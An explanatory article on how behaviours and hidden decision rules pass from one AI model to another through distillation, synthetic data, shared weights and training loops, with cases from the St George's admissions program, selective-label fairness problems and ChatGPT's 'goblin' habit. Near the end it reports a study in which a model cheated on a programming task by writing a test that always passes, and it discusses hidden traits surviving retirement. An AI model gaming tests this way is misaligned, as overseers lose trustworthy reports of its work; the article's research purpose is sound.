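# How behaviours and hidden decision rules pass from one AI model to another, and what retiring a system removes

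## How one model's behaviour can reach another

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) often use older models to build new ones. They train the new model on text that an earlier model wrote, have another model score its answers, or start from weights (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that several models share. Each of these practices can pass behaviour from an older model to a newer one, including behaviour that nobody chose or noticed. This matters most when an organisation withdraws a system because of how it behaved. Whether retiring a system also removes its policies depends on what a policy is, where copies of it can exist, and what "retired" covers.

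### Policies and the systems that carry them

A policy is the mapping from situations to actions or answers that a system actually follows, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Suppose a bank's loan screener approves or declines applications based mostly on income and debts, but declines every applicant from one postcode, whatever they earn. The postcode rule is not in any manual, and the rejection letters give no reasons. This is a hidden decision rule, meaning a part of a policy that is undisclosed and does not show in ordinary use or documentation. To find it, someone would have to submit pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode.

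Different programs can follow the same policy. Suppose the bank buys a replacement from another vendor, with a different architecture and different weights, and the vendor trains it to reproduce the old screener's decisions on 50,000 past applications. If enough of those applications came from the postcode whose applicants the old screener declined, the new one will probably decline them too, even though an engineer comparing the two sets of weights would find nothing in common. The new screener may match the old one only on the kinds of application in the 50,000 and decide differently on others.

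Researchers use the word "policy" in the same way for language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), for example, treats a model before and after training as two policies, and describes each by the probability it gives to every possible next token, given the text so far.

### How a model gets its policy

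In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting weights are called a base model, and developers train further models from them. Much of the pretraining text now comes from other models. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which published six open models as *K2-Horizon* (2026), generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining alone.

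Fine-tuning then adjusts the pretrained weights for particular uses. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply example prompts with example answers, and training makes those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. To train the reasoning model *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek generated 16 answers to each question. A correct answer to a mathematics problem scored 1 and a wrong one 0, and training favoured answers that scored above their group's average. An answer generated this way, together with any reasoning that precedes it, is called a rollout. Developers can save rollouts and use them as SFT data for another model.

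Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so many researchers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them, called an adapter. If *W* is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the adapted model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Training then adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The 16 is the adapter's "rank". *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used the same rank for a chain of models trained on one another's outputs. An adapter fits in a small separate file, and anyone with the same base model can attach it.

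### What written answers leave out

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In sequence distillation, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote. Logit distillation gives the student more information by training it to match the probability that the teacher assigns to every token in the vocabulary at each position in the text. Logits are the teacher's raw scores *z* for those tokens, and the formula *p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*) turns them into probabilities.

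Suppose a letter begins "Your application is" and only three words can follow. Two teachers might have these probabilities:

| Next word | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| approved | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| pending | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| refused | 0.05 | 0.25 |

If each teacher answers the prompt once, both will most likely write "approved", and a student trained on that single answer learns the same thing from either. The logits distinguish the teachers at once, because A's second choice is delay and B's is refusal. Sequence distillation on the word "approved" minimises −ln *p*(approved), which is 0.36 for any student that gives the word a probability of 0.70, however the student divides the remaining 0.30. Logit distillation minimises a distance between whole distributions, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*). If A is the teacher and the student has B's probabilities,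 the divergence is 0.32, so training continues to correct the student until the probabilities of the second and third words match as well. Hundreds of samples from the same prompt would also reveal the difference, but a dataset with one or two answers per prompt would not.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, saying that sequence distillation passes on only the surface form of the teacher's outputs. Logits are also limited, since they describe the teacher only at positions in the training text. If no training prompt resembles a loan application, the student gets at best an indirect trace of the postcode rule. The same limit applies to any behaviour switched on by a particular input feature, called a trigger.

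Developers use both methods and some in between. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team trained its smaller models in two steps. Each student first trained on teachers' written responses, then wrote its own answers while training pulled its logits towards the teacher's. Training a student on its own answers, as scored by a teacher, is called on-policy distillation. *Motif 3* (2026) combines seven specialist teachers in this way but takes only one number from the teacher per token, the log probability of the token the student has just written. In the example above, if the student wrote "pending", training would use the probability of 0.25 that Teacher A gives that word, but not its probabilities for the other two words.

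### Three routes

A model can most directly pick up another model's behaviour by imitating its outputs. *K2-Horizon* describes training examples that the K2 Team generated with models from other companies, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. The examples carried traces of the models that wrote them. Many of these models called themselves Claude or ChatGPT in their reasoning. The text from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 often mentioned a "desired oververbosity" level, an instruction that was not in the prompt. In one snapshot of the synthetic data, 9.2% of examples mentioned it. The use of the same unusual phrase by models from two companies suggests a common earlier source, though the phrase alone is not enough to identify it.

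The K2 Team dealt with such quirks by filtering, which means removing training examples that show an unwanted trait (a measurable behavioural tendency) before the student trains on them. Its program rejects any example in which the assistant refers to an absent instruction and checks which model the assistant claims to be. Most of the program's rules began with a bad example that got through the earlier ones. This is a sensible way to catch visible faults, but somebody has to notice a fault first, and by definition nobody has noticed a hidden decision rule.

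One model can also imitate another without anyone intending it. DeepSeek's researchers say they did not deliberately include synthetic data in the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for *DeepSeek-R1*. They used ordinary web pages and e-books. But some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the researchers acknowledge that their base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly.

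A developer can also train the next version of a system on the current version's outputs. DeepSeek first made R1-Zero by applying RL directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1-Zero reasoned well but wrote badly, mixing Chinese and English. The team then collected its reasoning on thousands of prompts and kept the readable solutions with correct answers. Human annotators and DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model, rewrote these in a more natural style to create the first training data for R1. After a round of RL, the team collected about 600,000 more reasoning examples from the partly trained R1, again keeping only correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples on other subjects, some of them from DeepSeek-V3's SFT data. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, write that this process let R1 "inherit the reasoning capabilities of its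 predecessor".

That pipeline selected for correct answers and legible text, so a habit that affects neither would pass through it, whether a turn of phrase or something like the postcode rule. There is also plenty of material for such reuse. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) cites an estimate that generating rollouts took 87% of the energy spent on post-training one open reasoning model, OLMo 3 32B Think. Developers ordinarily throw the rollouts away afterwards, but the paper proposes that they save and share them, and that students be trained on them. Using them naively produced worse students than ordinary distillation did, so the practice takes some care. If it spreads, far more of each model's behaviour will remain in archives after the model is gone.

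The remaining route is through shared components, which doesn't require one model to imitate another. Two models that start from the same weights may show the same behaviour because both had it from the beginning. The K2 Team trained five specialists from one checkpoint of its largest model, for search, tool use and other domains, and then merged their weights into a single model. A behaviour present in that checkpoint could have reached the merged model through any of the five. An adapter can also carry a trait into every copy of the base model it is attached to. A biased grader rewards the same bias in every model it scores. DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 to judge some of the answers that went into R1's training data. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model being trained also graded its own answers on tasks without a checkable answer, and RL improved both abilities together.

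Real pipelines combine these routes. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists for DeepSeek-V4, each with its own SFT and RL, and distilled them into one student using the full set of logits. The objective was the weighted sum Σ *w<sub>i</sub>* *D*<sub>KL</sub>(π<sub>student</sub> ‖ π<sub>*i*</sub>), where each term measures how far the student's policy is from one specialist's. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds the same idea of combining specialist teachers in MiMo-V2-Flash, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2. The K2 Team then used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a source of training data for K2-Horizon, which extended the chain from DeepSeek's specialists to a second organisation. Vo and colleagues call such a chain, in which each model produces training data for the next, a lineage.

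Starting weights can also affect what a student model learns by imitating a teacher. In subliminal learning, a student acquires a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait, such as lists of numbers. In early experiments, this happened mainly when the teacher and student shared a base model or already behaved alike.

### Four things "retired" can mean

Retirement means withdrawing a system from use, with or without deleting what it leaves behind. In the mildest case, the bank stops sending applications to the screener, but the file with the weights still exists and anyone with access can start the screener again. Some models are never retired in this way because they never enter service. DeepSeek, for example, kept the weights of its specialist teachers in central storage and loaded them whenever they were needed to train the student.

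Deleting the weights removes the policy from one place, but the bank still has its log of past decisions, and a vendor can train a new screener on that log as easily as before.

Deleting a model's outputs means deleting the log and any synthetic datasets and saved rollouts. This prevents future models from imitating them only if the organisation holds every copy, which it often does not. For example, the K2 Team has published 21.6 terabytes of training data under open licences, and nobody can withdraw the copies that others have already downloaded.

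None of these steps affects models that have already learned from the system. Deletion of descendants means also removing students trained on its outputs, models built from its weights, and compressed or merged versions of either. Someone must first identify those models. K2-Horizon's public release alone includes 380 checkpoints and 23 compressed builds, not counting anything outsiders have made from them. A regulator's deletion order may cover only some of these models.

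Withdrawing the screener and making all three deletions would still leave the original cause of the postcode rule in place. If the screener learned the rule from the decisions of the bank's loan officers, a new screener trained on the same archive may learn it again without copying anything from the old one.

### What counts as evidence of copying

For this reason, a successor that shows the old behaviour did not necessarily get it from its predecessor. The two may share a cause, or the behaviour may be common among models of that kind. A case for copying also needs a control successor, built in the same way but without the suspected source, that does not show the behaviour. The bank could train two new screeners from the same starting point on the same applications, one using the old screener's decisions as answers and the other using decisions from somewhere else. If both decline applications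 from the postcode, the old screener is not the explanation, or at least not the only one.

Mansurov and colleagues ran a control of this sort. They trained a teacher on questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and had it generate number sequences. A small student trained on those sequences, Qwen3-0.6B, rose from 26.26% to 29.80% on GPQA Diamond, a harder portion of the test. A control student, whose teacher was otherwise similar but had never trained on GPQA, also rose, to 28.28%. The first student's gain of 3.54 points was therefore only 1.52 points larger than the control's, a difference of three questions out of 198. The result was much clearer when the teachers wrote ordinary English responses. The control student then did not improve, while the other gained 5.05 points, or ten questions.

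Vo and colleagues took a similar precaution in their work on lineages. To check whether the procedure itself produced the trait, they ran the same data generation, filter and fine-tuning with a first-generation parent that had never received the trait. They also tested the untouched base model to check whether it already had the trait.

Such controls are rare outside research settings because a company would have to pay to train the successor twice. Without a control, investigators rely on weaker evidence, such as records of what went into the training data or a shared quirk so unusual that the two models are unlikely to have developed it separately.

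## An admissions program trained on past selection decisions

In the late 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wrote a program to do the first round of student selection. The school had about 2,000 applicants a year for 150 places and interviewed roughly a quarter of them. *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), describes how Franglen analysed the selectors' choices, wrote a program to imitate them and kept modifying it. By 1979 its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings, and by 1982 it was doing all the initial selection.

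The selectors had been marking down women and applicants with non-European names, and the program did the same. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities were less likely to get an interview whatever their academic record, and as many as 60 applicants a year may have missed one purely because of their sex or racial origin. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, later wrote in *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020) that the program's weighting against "non Caucasian" applicants was much heavier than its weighting against women. When Collier confronted Franglen, Franglen replied, "It used to be worse", which could refer to an earlier version of the program or to the selectors.

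In today's terms this was distillation, with the panel as teacher and the program as student, although Franglen did by hand what a learning algorithm would do now. Success was measured by agreement with the panel, but high agreement is a poor test for a penalty of this size. Sixty applicants out of 2,000 is 3%. If 60 others got the interviews instead, the penalties changed about 6% of decisions, so a program without penalties that otherwise matched the panel would still have agreed with it in about 94% of cases.

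Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the body that enforced Britain's race relations law, in December 1986. The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988 and found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Many of the staff involved in selection did not know what the program contained, and those who did had not reported the bias. The bias was not apparent from the make-up of the student body either. At St George's, 12% of students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, but nobody could interpret such figures without knowing the proportion among applicants. The Commission therefore recommended that the application form ask about racial origin. Four days after the report was published, a written answer in the UK Parliament's *St Georges Medical School* record stated that the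 school accepted the findings and had revised its procedures. The school also offered places to three people it had rejected. The case is now listed in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from automated systems.

Withdrawing the program did not remove the preferences it had copied. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. After adjusting for qualifications and some other differences, applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.74). A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin. Because these figures are national, they don't show whether the new procedures at St George's worked, but they suggest that selectors were following a rule much like Franglen's without using his program.

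### How a penalty returns through a proxy

A school might try to get rid of such a rule by hiding the group from the next system. Suppose a screening program has logged 1,000 decisions, 500 on applicants from group A and 500 on applicants from group B. The two groups are equally qualified, but the program applies an undisclosed penalty to group B, so it invites 300 applicants from A (60%) and 150 from B (30%). The school retires the program, removes the group label from the log and trains a successor on the rest.

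The log still records where each applicant went to school. Of the 500 applicants in group B, 400 attended a school in one district, compared with 100 of the 500 in group A. School district is therefore a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about a forbidden one.

| School | Group A | Group B | Invited by the old program | Rate in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the district | 100 | 400 | 60 + 120 = 180 | 36% |
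| Elsewhere | 400 | 100 | 240 + 30 = 270 | 54% |

If the successor invites applicants at the rates in the log, it will invite 252 from group A (50.4%) and 198 from group B (39.6%). The gap is now 10.8 percentage points instead of 30, so 36% of the penalty has returned. Some of the disadvantage has also shifted to group A applicants who went to school in the district. The old program invited 60 of these 100 applicants, and the successor invites 36.

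The 36% is the square of 0.6, the correlation between group and district here. More generally, if the groups are equally qualified and the successor reproduces the logged rates, the share of the penalty that returns equals *R*², the fraction of the variation in group membership that the remaining features can predict. Each extra proxy raises this share, and a real application form has dozens of features. If the proxies are each as strong as the district and independent of each other within each group, two return 53% of the penalty and three return 66%.

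This assumes that the successor invites applicants at the logged rates. Many systems instead give every applicant the more likely decision. If such a successor knew only whether applicants came from the district, it would refuse everyone who did, because their invitation rate (36%) is below half, and invite everyone else. It would invite 80% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap of 60 points, or twice the original penalty. Grades and other information would soften this in practice, but a copy can be harsher than the original.

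Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) also object, in *Distill-and-Compare*, that removing race from the inputs leaves the bias in the past decisions or outcomes used as labels. They add that it spreads the bias across all the features correlated with race, which makes it harder to find and correct.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

The school could also try to check whether the old rule had been a mistake, but it would need to know how the 550 refused applicants would have done as students. It has records only for those of the 450 invited applicants who enrolled. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail. A defendant held in jail until trial has no chance to miss it, so the records contain no evidence about whether the judge was right to expect the defendant to miss it.

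If group B had to clear a higher bar, the log might show that students admitted from it did better on average than those from group A. That difference would be suggestive but not conclusive, because the averages also depend on how widely ability varies within each group. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) proposes a stronger method, called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being stricter than others. Suppose one judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and another, with similar cases, releases 80. Researchers know what happened to the lenient judge's 90, so they can have a model choose ten of them to detain and compare the failure rate among the remaining 80 with the strict judge's. After 1982, researchers could not have made this comparison at the screening stage at St George's, because one program made every decision.

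Fairness tests can fail for the same reason. A common test, equality of opportunity, compares the share of qualified applicants that a system accepts in each group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that the gap between groups is always zero if an organisation calculates it only from people it accepted. Everyone in that sample was accepted, so the share is 100% in both groups, however severe the penalty.

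A natural fix is to have a model predict the missing outcomes, but the old system's decisions distort this too. When an organisation fills in the gaps with predictions, the difference it measures between the qualified shares of two groups is the true difference plus *r*<sub>1</sub>*ε*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>0</sub>*ε*<sub>0</sub>, where *r* is the fraction of a group that the system refused and *ε* is the average prediction error among those refused. In the example, the old program refused 70% of group B and 40% of group A. If the predictions underestimate the qualified share of refused applicants by ten points in both groups, group B will look three points less qualified than group A, although the two are equal, because the program refused more of group B.

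The problem can get worse if the organisation then retrains only on the outcomes it observed. The same three researchers give a small example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026). Loan applicants come in two types, *x* = −1 (90% of them) and *x* = +1 (10%), and all of them would repay. The model has one adjustable number, *θ*, between zero and some maximum. It puts the probability of repayment at 1/(1 + e<sup>−*θx*</sup>), and the lender accepts anyone for whom *θx* is at least zero. If the model is trained on everyone's outcomes, the best value of *θ* is zero, and the lender accepts all applicants. But if *θ* starts even slightly above zero, the lender accepts only the +1 type. They all repay, and retraining on them pushes *θ* to its maximum. The model then gives the other 90% of applicants the lowest score it can, and later data can't correct this because the lender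 never lends to them.

Their remedy is to give each refused applicant a range of plausible repayment probabilities and train against the worst case within it. The resulting error has a limit, which shrinks as the lender refuses fewer people or narrows the ranges. In a lending experiment, the method came close to what a lender with complete outcome data could achieve. The method depends on the ranges being right, and someone has to justify them without seeing the refused applicants' outcomes.

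Testing the system on its own records won't reveal the problem. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes an equivalent problem in software that recommends products or videos, where users give feedback only on recommended items. Adding that feedback to the training data amplifies the bias, and adding it to the test data biases the evaluation in the same way.

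### Training on a system's own decisions

In the lending example the labels were at least true, since the accepted applicants really did repay. A developer may also use an old system's decisions themselves as the correct answers for the next one. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how far such a loop can drift. Their process starts with *n*<sub>0</sub> examples labelled by people. Each round adds *m* new examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the latest model, and the developer trains a new model on everything collected so far. At every round *t*,

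|E[*φ*(*x*, *y*)] − E[*φ*(*x*, *f<sub>t</sub>*(*x*))]| ≤ ((*m* + *k*)/*m*) *δ*

*x* is an input, such as an application, *y* is the label a person would give it, and *f<sub>t</sub>*(*x*) is the model's label at round *t*. The function *φ* is any measure of bias the developer wants to track, such as one that equals 1 when an applicant from group B is refused and 0 otherwise. E is the average over examples from the original human-labelled distribution and over the randomness of sampling and training. The left side is the distance between the model's bias and that of the human labels. On the right, *δ* is the calibration error, the most that one round of training on *n*<sub>0</sub> examples can move the model's average *φ* away from that of its training data. The result assumes that this error doesn't grow as the dataset does, and that the inputs keep coming from the same distribution.

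The factor comes from a balancing argument. Suppose the bias of the accumulated data has drifted by *b* from the human level. A model trained on that data can be off by *b* + *δ*. Its labels make up a fraction *k*/(*m* + *k*) of the new data, and the rest are fresh human labels with no drift. The drift stops growing once *b* = (*b* + *δ*)*k*/(*m* + *k*), which gives *b* = *kδ*/*m*. The model can then be off by *b* + *δ* = (*m* + *k*)*δ*/*m*.

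If *δ* is two percentage points and half of the new labels come from people, the bias can drift by at most four points. If a fifth come from people, the limit is ten points. With no new human labels, *m* is zero and there is no limit. This would have been the case at St George's if anyone had refitted the program to its own decisions after 1982.

Fresh human labels prevent drift, but they remove a bad rule only if the people supplying them have stopped following it. The bound measures distance from the human labels, and at St George's those labels contained the penalties. A loop that was perfectly stable in Taori and Hashimoto's sense would therefore have kept the selectors' discrimination at its original level indefinitely.

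The size of *δ* depends a good deal on how the model turns probabilities into answers. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of female health workers, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A classifier that always gives the likelier label calls them all nurses, so the next dataset has too many nurses. One that samples labels in proportion to their probabilities keeps the ratio at two to one. In the admissions example, the same difference turned a 30-point penalty into either 11 points or 60.

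Their experiments mostly followed this pattern:

- In an image-labelling task where half the pictures showed dogs, the share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 points over 90 rounds with 80% model-labelled data, and by 0.3 points with 50%. Image classifiers that fit their training data very closely tend to behave like samplers, which probably explains the stability.
- In a task that included labelling people as male or female, the researchers looked at activities where about 70% of the human labels said female. The initial model already said female 90% of the time. With an error that large the bound allows figures above 100%, so it says nothing useful, and after 16 rounds the model reached 97% with 80% model-labelled data and 95% with 50%. Activities with a male majority drifted towards male.
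- With GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, they counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. When the model sampled its words, the average went from 0.4 to 0.6 per text in 13 rounds. When it searched for the most likely text, the average went from 2.5 to 5.7, which is more than the bound permits.

The GPT-2 result is a reason for caution when using the formula in practice. The theorem requires the largest calibration error that any relevant dataset could produce, but the researchers estimated it from the first model alone, which can make the estimate too low. An organisation checking whether its own loop is stable would have the same difficulty estimating this maximum.

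Research from 2026 on language models gives conflicting results on how often drift happens. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small model on its own professional biographies. They then tested how well it identified the professions of real men and women, and calculated a gap score from the squared differences between the sexes. When they gave the model the first 30 tokens of real biographies to continue, the gap score rose from 13.18 to 19.38 in five rounds. When they restarted each round from the original model and passed on only the text, the score was 17.92.

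They say bias grows before ordinary quality measures show any damage, which seems too strong. The measure that improved was perplexity, which is lower when text is easier for a model to predict. They calculated it on each round's training data, and a model's own writing is naturally easy for it to predict. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 42 to 32. Bias did increase in most of their runs, but not steadily. When the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the gap score rose to 18.82 in the second round and was back down to 13.45 by the fifth.

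In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and trained each new model on its predecessor's text. Most traits held steady or faded. When models wrote free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs showed a clear increase. The increases were also fragile. Optimism grew in one setting that began with 24 example texts, but nearly vanished when the researchers used 26. Traits grew reliably only in preference training, where a model learns to favour one answer over another, and only when each round continued from the previous round's weights.

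When a system is retired, the traits that held steady are more troubling than the few that grew, because a hidden rule can outlast the system without getting stronger. With enough data, one trait lasted at least 20 cycles, although every cycle started from the original weights and received only text from the previous model.

Restarting from clean weights slowed or prevented growth in both studies, and it is one of the easier precautions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) covers a related problem, the loss of rare content when models train on their own output, and recommends mixing in real human data at every round instead of only at the start. It also advises keeping one model trained on human data frozen as a reference when several models supply one another's data. Developers create the same kind of loop when they use a chatbot's answers to train its successor.

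### Copying a system to find its rule

Imitation can also expose a hidden rule. Tan and colleagues wanted to examine risk scores whose owners would not disclose the formula or let outsiders submit test cases. Their method needs only a table listing each person's features, the score they received and what happened to them afterwards. A mimic model is trained on the table to predict the undisclosed score, and an outcome model is trained to predict what happened. Both are transparent models that add up a separate contribution from each feature, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features, so a researcher can plot the effect of age, say, in each model and compare the curves. A difference suggests that the undisclosed system treats age differently than the outcomes justify.

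They first tried it on rules they already knew. One was a score for whether a person stopped by New York police had a weapon, with three points for a suspicious object and one each for the sight or sound of criminal activity and a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 scored stops, the mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave zero to everything else. They also tried a Chicago Police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The police had published 16 features and said the score used eight. The mimic model gave weight to those eight and almost none to the others, which included race and sex.

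The results for COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, are less certain. The mimic model rated African Americans as higher risk, and white people as lower risk, than the recorded outcomes supported. But it reproduced the scores poorly, with a typical error of about two points on a ten-point scale, and more flexible models did no better. Tan and colleagues also tested for missing information. If the score uses a useful feature that the table lacks, both models should tend to make errors on the same people. The two sets of errors correlated at 0.10 to 0.13, so part of the apparent racial difference may come from information the researchers didn't have. The recorded outcomes may also reflect past discrimination.

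Selective labels can also affect the outcome model. Tan and colleagues applied the method to Lending Club, a company that rated the loans it arranged, using data on loans it had financed. Such an audit can compare the ratings with repayment records for people who got a loan, but people who were turned away have no such records. The mimic model doesn't need outcome data, and it may be enough for finding a penalty like the one at St George's.

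This kind of audit does need the group label. Tan and colleagues deliberately give the student model features such as race and sex, even if the original system never used them, because this reveals penalties applied through proxies. An auditor who trained a student on the 1,000 admissions decisions with the label included would find the 30-point gap at once. Without the label, the auditor would see only that the old program preferred some schools to others. If the admitting school had deleted the log to stop a successor from learning the rule, the auditor would have nothing to train the student on.

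## ChatGPT's goblin habit after its source was retired

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), staff then began checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to include those words. They found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers since the launch, and "gremlin" 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

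The words mostly turned up in metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins". The habit did little harm, but it is an unusually good test of what retiring a source removes, because anyone can count uses of "goblin", OpenAI could search its own training data for the word, and the company withdrew the apparent source while the models stayed in use.

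### The reward for a nerdy style

Goblin mentions rose again with GPT-5.4 in early 2026, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in one of ChatGPT's personalities. Users could choose a personality, which worked partly through a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message). The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described a "playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

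A prompt that asks for playfulness will produce some odd imagery without special training. But mentions of goblins had been growing from model to model, so OpenAI suspected the training too. With help from Codex, its coding agent, it compared answers from RL training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it was higher on average for answers with those words than for answers without them.

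Comparing answers to the same task rules out the explanation that some topics both call for goblins and earn high scores. It doesn't show that the word itself raised the scores, because answers that mention goblins are probably more playful throughout, and the reward was for playfulness. OpenAI could check by replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in each answer and scoring it again. If the scores hardly changed, another reward for playful writing might well produce the same kind of habit with a different creature.

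The Nerdy reward probably amplified a tendency that ChatGPT already had, since RL strengthens answers that a model sometimes writes anyway. OpenAI says the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1, and one user's chat logs support this. *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), by the language blogger Ace Linguist, dates the first "gremlin" in those logs to 23 November 2024, in a chat with GPT-4o, and the first "goblin" to 27 March 2025. The blogger links the words to casual conversation and guesses that ChatGPT learned them from posts on Tumblr and Reddit, where people call themselves goblins and gremlins. One person's logs can't show how common the words were.

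### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but it found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt.

Every personality runs on the same weights, so training one can change the others. Suppose the model's logit for "goblin" at some point in an answer is *a* without the Nerdy prompt and *a* + *b* with it. Training that makes the word more probable under the Nerdy prompt can increase either *a* or *b*, and normally increases both. Any increase in *a* also makes the word more probable without the prompt. For a rare word, adding 1.1 to *a* roughly triples the probability in both conditions, for example from 0.78% to 2.3% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it. If this simple picture is right, the equal proportional growth that OpenAI saw means that nearly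 all the change was in *a*. Equal growth also leaves the ratio between Nerdy and the rest of ChatGPT unchanged, so the large gap between them would have to come from the prompt itself or from earlier training.

OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. It does not report a control run without the Nerdy reward, so something else in the training could have raised both rates. The reward is still the most likely cause, given the audit.

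Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, cite the goblin case as a reason to study when a habit stays with the prompt it was learned under. They propose that a model has a default persona, which it shows without special instructions, and that this persona also influences its behaviour under other prompts. Training that changes the default persona should therefore affect behaviour under many prompts. They fine-tuned two small models on four behaviours under 15 different system prompts. Before each training run, they measured how far the prompt moved the model's internal activations from their default state. The further it moved them, the more the behaviour stayed with that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

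One of the behaviours was mentioning goblins. The table shows the share of answers that mention a goblin after the researchers trained each model under "You are a helpful assistant", a prompt close to the default. The penalty uses KL divergence to measure how far the model's answers without a system prompt drift from its original ones.

| Model | Training | Same prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
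| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | With penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |

When Zhao and colleagues used a "Playful Mentor" prompt instead, the habit mostly stayed confined to that prompt, with a gap of 61.9 percentage points between its rate there and its rate under the others. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's explanation, since Nerdy was also a playful mentor. However, they measure confinement by subtracting one rate from the other, so a habit that tripled both under one prompt (from 0.78%) and elsewhere (from 0.01%) would also count as confined.

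Earlier training also affected how far a habit spread. The researchers first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then taught it a quite different habit, flattering the user, under other prompts. The flattery spread more widely than it did without the goblin training, and the gap for flattery fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. Commercial models go through many rounds of training, so a developer can't easily predict how far the next habit will spread.

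The goblin experiments used supervised fine-tuning, whereas OpenAI's reward worked through reinforcement learning (RL). The paper's best evidence on RL comes from a programming task in which the model could get full marks by writing a test that always passed. After training under one prompt, Qwen3-4B cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating.

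### The loop through saved answers

Shared weights can spread a habit within one model. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that runs through training data and can take the habit into the next model:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses the word more often in its rollouts.
4. Developers use some of those rollouts as SFT data.
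5. SFT makes the word more probable still.

The fourth step can separate the habit from its source. If developers reuse a Nerdy answer as training data without the Nerdy prompt, SFT teaches the model to write that way for everybody. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

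Training on earlier models' text might have kept the habit steady without increasing it. When Roe and colleagues trained chains of models on their predecessors' text, most traits stayed level or faded. The growth OpenAI saw probably depended on the reward, which reinforced the word again each time training applied the reward.

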